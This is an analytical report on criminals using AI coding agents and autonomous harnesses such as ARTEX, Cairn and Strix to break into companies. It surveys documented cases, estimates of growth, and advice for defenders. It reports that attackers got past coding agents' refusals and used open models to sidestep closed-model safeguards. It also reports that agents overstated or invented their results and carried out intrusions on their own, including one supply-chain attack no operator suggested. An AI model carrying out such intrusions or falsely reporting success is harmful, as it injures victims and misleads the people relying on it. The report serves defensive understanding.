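GLM-5.3 ranks between the closed models released in March and April, which were six to seven months old in October. The lag is shorter when measured between release dates, because GLM-5.3 came out in August, four to five months after those models. AISI measures it that way and found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's higher figure therefore doesn't mean that the gap has grown again.

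Both ways of counting are useful. The time between releases shows how long safeguards on a closed model can keep a new ability away from criminals. If a company releases a closed model in January with safeguards that never fail, an attacker can avoid them by May or June by downloading an open model of about the same ability. The safeguards still restrict everyone who uses the closed model, including defenders, so from then on they do less good but are just as inconvenient.

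The delay helps if defenders use it. Project Glasswing's members, for example, could look for flaws before criminals had a comparable model. But four or five months is a short time to also get fixes onto millions of machines. AISI likewise concludes that defenders have little time to prepare.

For the shops in these campaigns, the delay had probably already ended. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did the break-ins in Gambit's case and probably in the September campaign, is cheap and unlikely to have been close to the best model available, but it was good enough to get into dozens of companies. Perfect safeguards on every future closed model would not prevent such break-ins, because a model that can break into an ordinary shop is already public. The delay matters much more for well-defended targets such as banks, where an attacker may need abilities that only the newest closed models have.

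### Harnesses are free too

Limits on model weights would not affect the harnesses. Cairn, Strix and Hermes are open-source programs that contain no model, and an operator can connect them to whichever model is available. Gambit's operator changed Strix's model partway through the campaign. Even if governments stopped all new open-weight releases, criminals could keep running the same harnesses on models they had already downloaded, or on closed models whose safeguards they could bypass.

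Limiting the harnesses instead would be difficult. Security testers use Strix and Cairn for legitimate work. Copies are already widespread, and a programmer with a good coding model could probably write a basic replacement fairly quickly.

The harnesses also complicate Amodei's proposal for testing. A test before release measures a model with the harnesses available at the time. AISI says its results probably understate the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. If someone publishes a better harness six months later, the same weights can do more than the testers found. The maker of an open model can then only publish a warning, while the maker of a closed one can test again and tighten its safeguards.

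Ji credits AI companies with the improvement in the tools, and the tests support her on the models. Some of the improvement probably came from the harnesses, which let agents share discoveries and work for hours without a person. It is hard to say how much, because the records from the two campaigns don't include the same model attacking the same sites without a harness.

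## Earlier cases, and whether such attacks are increasing

People were using AI agents to carry out parts of break-ins more than a year before Fortune's article. Investigators described four of those cases in enough detail to compare how much of the work the person still did in each.

### The four cases

In the summer of 2025, a hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, then demanded money from them. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the victims included government, health care, emergency services and religious organisations, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the method "vibe hacking" and says the hacker gave Claude standing preferences for how to work but let it decide which data to take and how to word the demands. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence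 team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to the security news site OODA Loop. He added that one sophisticated person could now do what had perhaps taken a team. He described no mistakes by Claude, so it is hard to tell how much the hacker had to correct it.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code for espionage. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and that only some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that Claude had carried out 80–90% of it independently, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that people made perhaps four to six important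 decisions per attack, such as whether to move from scouting a target to breaking in. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

In June 2026, researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis) published a much fuller record. An attacker had run Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on a third party's server. TechRadar reports that when the third party noticed, it copied the whole working folder and gave it to the researchers, who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker had breached 14 companies. In many cases he typed only vague requests and left Claude to find the weaknesses, write the code and collect the passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The agents' safeguards stopped some of his requests,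 but he got past most of them. Even with the agents' help, he left many clues to his identity and location, and the researchers found no sign that he had sold the access or extorted the companies.

The person did the most in the fourth case. Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, used SpaceX's AI coding assistant, Cursor, inside company networks in April and May 2026. Gambit discovered this from a server the gang had left exposed, according to Ynetnews' *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. Reuters counted at least seven breached companies, including a Belgian chemical company, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that Gambit counted 10 victims.

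Many of the agent's commands failed at first, and the hackers refined their instructions until some worked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. OODA Loop compares the record to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call". Sela told Reuters that the AI had probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster".

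### Whether the cases form a trend

| Case | Published | Organisations | Attacker | Evidence | Measure of the AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion | August 2025 | At least 17 | One skilled criminal | Anthropic's own monitoring | None, only "end-to-end" |
| Espionage | November 2025 | About 30 targets, some breached | State-sponsored group | Anthropic's own monitoring | 80–90% of the operation |
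| Vague prompts | June 2026 | 14 breached | One low-skilled person | Over 1,000 agent sessions | None, only examples of prompts |
| Cursor | August 2026 | 7 (Reuters) or 10 (Gambit) | Ransomware gang | The gang's exposed server | 30–50% faster |

The four cases don't show people steadily handing over more of the work, because people were more involved in the Cursor case than in the two from 2025.

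The two numerical estimates are also hard to compare, because one measures speed and the other measures the share of work people still did. Working 30–50% faster, the ransomware gang would finish a ten-hour job in about 6.7 to 7.7 hours, saving roughly a quarter to a third of its time. If the spies did only 10–20% of their old work and the rest took none of their time, they could have run five to ten times as many attacks.

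The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An agent sends many small requests, so it can carry out 90% of the actions in an attack while a person makes most of the decisions that matter. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, not the hours people spent planning elsewhere. Sela's figure is closer to what an attacker would care about, but it is an informed guess, and he gave it as a 20-point range.

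Different kinds of attackers might also leave very different records, even when they use the same agent. A ransomware gang that already knows how to break in can correct the agent, and has good reason to, since a clumsy step inside a company's network could alert the victim. A beginner has little to contribute, so he types vague requests and accepts the results.

The software attackers use does seem to have changed in the autumn of 2026. The attackers in all four earlier cases used coding assistants, which companies designed for a user who is present and reads the answers. The operators in the Gambit and NorForge cases used harnesses that keep working when no user is present. That makes long unattended attacks easier, though these cases are too few to tell how many attackers have switched.

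Lawfare notes that the man who breached 14 companies also struggled to make money from his access, as did another hacker, who broke into nine Mexican government agencies with the help of several AI models. It contrasts them with DragonForce and FulcrumSec, two extortion groups that have stolen data, negotiated with victims and sometimes been paid. If groups like these adopt agents, the harm could grow even if the agents don't improve, because the groups already know how to make money from stolen data.

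### Testing the "growing wave"

Forlini's statement that autonomous attacks are becoming more common relies on a comment by Ji, who gave no figures. Most of the evidence published since then concerns ARTEX, an open-source harness that a developer called "Autumn-27" released in July 2026 for authorised security testing. ARTEX does much the same job as Cairn. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October, after reports of abuse.

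The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a notice of 13 November, reports that attackers have used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Another attack, on customers of a cloud backup service, gave attackers a way into the accounts of more than 2,250 other organisations. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target, compared with an average of 23 hours in the September campaign.

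Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, collects further cases for Axios:

- The security company CrowdStrike saw one group use ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days in October.
- Amazon found hackers using ARTEX to steal access to AI models, which they then used to power more attacks.
- Google reported that hackers had used Cairn in an intrusion into the US aerospace sector.
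- Two technology companies, Railway and Chainstack, reported attacks involving ARTEX in the same week of November.

Sabin's article relies on recent announcements and interviews with two people who work for companies that respond to attacks, not on a statistical sample. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told her that his team was seeing more active attacks than ever. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said firms that help victims after a break-in were at capacity and that some were turning cases away. Hultquist's remark is more useful because it concerns a whole industry's workload, but that workload could have risen for reasons other than agents. CrowdStrike's 200 organisations were targets, and Sabin does not say how many the group got into.

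#### Check Point's study

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026), published on 5 November, has a clearer method. Researchers at the security company searched the internet for ARTEX control panels. They found 2,557 systems that were hosting a panel or had previously hosted one, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable. Ten were so badly configured that they exposed their full databases, and the findings about operators' behaviour come from those ten.

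Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports from the databases that operators mostly set a goal, then checked on progress, asked whether the agents had got in yet, or occasionally changed the priorities. In a campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the agents exchanged 400,791 messages over 292 objectives, about 1,370 per objective, and the operator typed nothing after setting the goals. Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, calls the objectives "targets", which may overstate the number of victims, since an operator can set several objectives for one company.

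That campaign produced 230 findings and earned the attacker $0. The agents sometimes mistook a normal response from a website's software for proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. This is the clearest example so far of why agents' own reports of success are unreliable. It also shows a drawback of leaving agents unsupervised, because a person who checked the wallet would have seen that it was empty.

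Check Point's study is good evidence that some criminals leave agents unattended for long periods. It can't show whether such attacks are increasing, because it covers only one point in time. Ten databases would also be too few to represent 2,557 systems even if the researchers had picked them at random.

#### Google's September report

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, covers the months since the company's previous report in May. According to that earlier report, the series draws on investigations of break-ins, misuse of Google's Gemini models and research by its analysts. These sources cover a great deal, but they cover Google's own customers and products best.

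The September report's main finding is that criminals and state-backed hackers are increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks, according to Townsend (2026) in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. In one intrusion that SecurityBrief describes, the attacker used a leaked access code to enter a company's cloud account, then switched on AI services and requested more computing power at the victim's expense.

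The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites the report's finding that accounts and keys for AI services more than doubled in price on criminal markets during 2026. The increase indirectly supports Forlini's claim, since it suggests that more criminals want to run models. But prices also rise when supply falls, and model makers have been banning more accounts and tightening their checks. Buyers may also want the accounts for other purposes, such as distillation.

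#### A count over time

The best evidence of growth is a count of ARTEX panels by the security company Intezer, which searched internet scan records from 1 June to 24 November. Intezer found 8,427 panels, only 831 of which had appeared before the developer withdrew the code, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). New panels rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week afterwards, and about 4,200 were online in the final week.

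Withdrawing the code may have helped it spread. Someone published an English translation the same day, and by late November nearly 18,500 people had bookmarked the translation on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The FBI estimates that the original received 1,500–2,000 bookmarks in ten weeks.

Intezer used one method for the whole period, so the rise can't be the result of researchers looking harder in November than in August. That makes it better evidence than the growing number of news stories. However, a panel that moves to a new address counts twice, and many panels belong to researchers and security testers. Even if three-quarters of the new panels were duplicates or harmless, about 1,900 would remain, more than twice as many as all the panels from before the withdrawal.

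Intezer measured how many people installed ARTEX, but a panel isn't evidence of an attack, and nobody has published a matching count of break-ins. Half of the panels stayed reachable for eight days or less. Their owners may have tried the program and lost interest, or they may be attackers who change servers often.

CrowdStrike found that "AI-enabled" threats almost doubled in 2025, according to The Qldr's *How AI is helping criminals target more victims online*. The same report found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer to another part of the system, down from 48 in 2024. "AI-enabled" covers far more than agents that attack on their own, so the doubling is only weak evidence about whether the attacks Forlini describes are increasing.

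Attacks by agents are therefore very probably increasing, from a low level, and the software for them is spreading quickly. It is much less clear that they are increasing cybercrime as a whole. Before the autumn's events, the security publication teiss warned that it would be inaccurate to say AI drives most attacks worldwide, and nothing published since gives agents' share of the total. One of the biggest incidents on Sabin's list shows no sign of AI. An unknown group put cryptocurrency-stealing code on about 178 major websites in less than a day by compromising a service they all used.

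### Why the known cases may mislead

Researchers learned about most of these attacks because somebody made a mistake. Aur0ra left a server exposed, the operators Fagerland watched left their panels without a password, and the man who breached 14 companies used a machine whose owner checked it. Check Point could read the databases of about 0.4% of the systems it found. Competent operators make fewer mistakes, so the known cases probably understate how many attacks there are and how skilled the attackers can be.

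Nobody knows how far they understate the number. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious Cairn panels. The total would be about 240 if one operator in ten leaves a panel open, or about 50 if one in two does. The FBI expects the total number of ARTEX installations to be much higher than the 1,600 or so that researchers could see, because others are behind firewalls or on private networks.

The same selection affects the evidence about supervision, probably in the opposite direction. A person who doesn't check whether the panel has a password may not check the agents much either. If careful operators also read the logs, correct mistakes and approve risky steps, the cases we know about make attacks look less closely supervised than they usually are. The Cursor case is a partial counterexample, since that gang was careless with its server but worked closely with the agent.

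Model makers find cases by a different route, but they can miss attacks that don't use their models. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaigns only because the attackers used Claude, and outsiders couldn't check what it saw. Check Point Research (2026) points out that Anthropic published no technical traces of the espionage campaign, such as addresses that other firms could search for, and that independent researchers disputed the disclosure for this reason. The case of the Mexican break-ins is easier to trust because investigators could recover a record of the attacks.

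Commercial interest tends to make the problem look bigger. On 16 November, Google announced in the latest edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The same day, in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), it offered a product to stop them. Within four days, Microsoft similarly published an analysis of ARTEX and then presented one of its own products as a defence in *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026). This doesn't make the findings false, and these companies have much of the best data, but commercial interest does affect which findings they publish and how they describe them.

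The FBI has nothing to sell, but its notice relies partly on the same companies' research, and its figure of 1,600 panels matches Check Point's. When several warnings appear in one week, some of the warnings may therefore be based on the same observation.

Attention also affects how many cases are reported. Gambit's report prompted Fagerland's search, and after the publicity about ARTEX many more people knew what to look for. Victims who would have called an attack ordinary in July may have looked for signs of an agent in November. Reported cases could therefore have risen even if the number of attacks had stayed the same, which is another reason to give Intezer's count more weight than the headlines.

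### The sceptical reading

A sceptic can accept all these cases and still argue that they matter little, because agents mainly speed up methods that attackers already had, and the victims are sites that somebody should have fixed long ago.

There is good evidence that hackers are mainly using AI to speed up their existing work. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that used the harness, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon, and says they did so "to accelerate their existing workflows". The National CIO Review's summary of Google's September findings likewise describes the current advantage as efficiency. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that hackers were fitting AI into their existing routines more than trying to automate whole attacks. Most of the weaknesses in Gambit's cases were also of familiar kinds.

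CrowdStrike also found that AI tools did not always make criminals more successful, because people with little knowledge relied on them to write malicious code. The cryptocurrency campaign that earned nothing is another example.

These attacks matter even though the method is old, because they have many victims. One operator got into about 100 companies in three weeks, and the South Korean attacks exposed tens of thousands of people's information. Speeding up the method also makes more small shops worth attacking.

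But the figure of 100 depends mostly on the agents' own reports, and hackers compromised 178 websites in a day without any apparent use of AI. Those 178 websites had a supplier in common, whereas the companies that the September agents broke into had no shared weakness, so no single repair would have protected them all.

The sceptics are mostly right about the methods, but that is not very reassuring while so many websites are poorly maintained. The agents also seem to do a little more than repeat known steps. Check Point found a case in which they identified and carried out a supply chain attack, which reaches a company through something another company supplies, without an operator suggesting it. A few more cases like that would considerably weaken the sceptics' case.

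### What defenders are advised to change

If most victims fall to known weaknesses, ordinary maintenance should prevent most of the break-ins. Mousicos reports that experts still consider good basic security sufficient. But the agents do change which systems need that security. The FBI warns that ARTEX is particularly good at finding less important systems that get less attention than a company's main site, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services that nobody has switched off. SharkNinja's support site and Cummins' vendor-run site, both attacked in the September campaign, fit that description. A company therefore needs a complete list of its systems on the internet, including those other firms run for it, before it can decide what to repair or remove.

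Speed is harder to deal with. Hultquist told Sabin that autonomous attacks may be easier to detect than a careful human because they create a lot of suspicious activity. The FBI agrees that ARTEX is noisy, but warns that defenders may have little time to respond before the agents reach their goal. An attack that takes under three hours can start and finish overnight, so an alert that nobody reads until morning is mainly useful for working out what happened. This favours systems that can lock an account or disconnect a server without waiting for approval. They will sometimes lock out a real customer or employee, and a shop has to decide how much of that it can tolerate.

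Defenders traditionally share lists of attackers' addresses and files so that everyone can block them. According to The Hacker News, these lists are a weak defence against ARTEX. The harness runs on the attacker's server, so it leaves no copy on the victim's machine, and agents can replace a blocked address within minutes. The article recommends watching for behaviour that stays the same across versions, such as sign-in attempts exactly one second apart or an application that gives itself new credentials. The lists remain useful for searching old logs. Intezer sells security software, but the argument doesn't depend on buying it.

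Companies that use AI also have to guard their access to it. In Amazon's case, hackers used stolen model access to run attacks, and in Google's, they set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account. Limits on spending, alerts for unusual use and short-lived keys would make that theft less valuable.

After the espionage campaign, Anthropic advised defenders to use AI in their own work, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic sells AI and would be expected to say this, but the advice makes sense for anyone who has to read thousands of log entries quickly. At the end of October, Google and its incident response arm, Mandiant, published detailed guidance for large organisations in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

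Much of this advice assumes a security team, which a mid-sized shop usually doesn't have. Such a shop would probably gain more from automatic updates, fewer exposed administration pages and a payment page hosted by a specialist company. Incident response firms are turning away cases, so a shop that waits until after a break-in to look for help may not find any.
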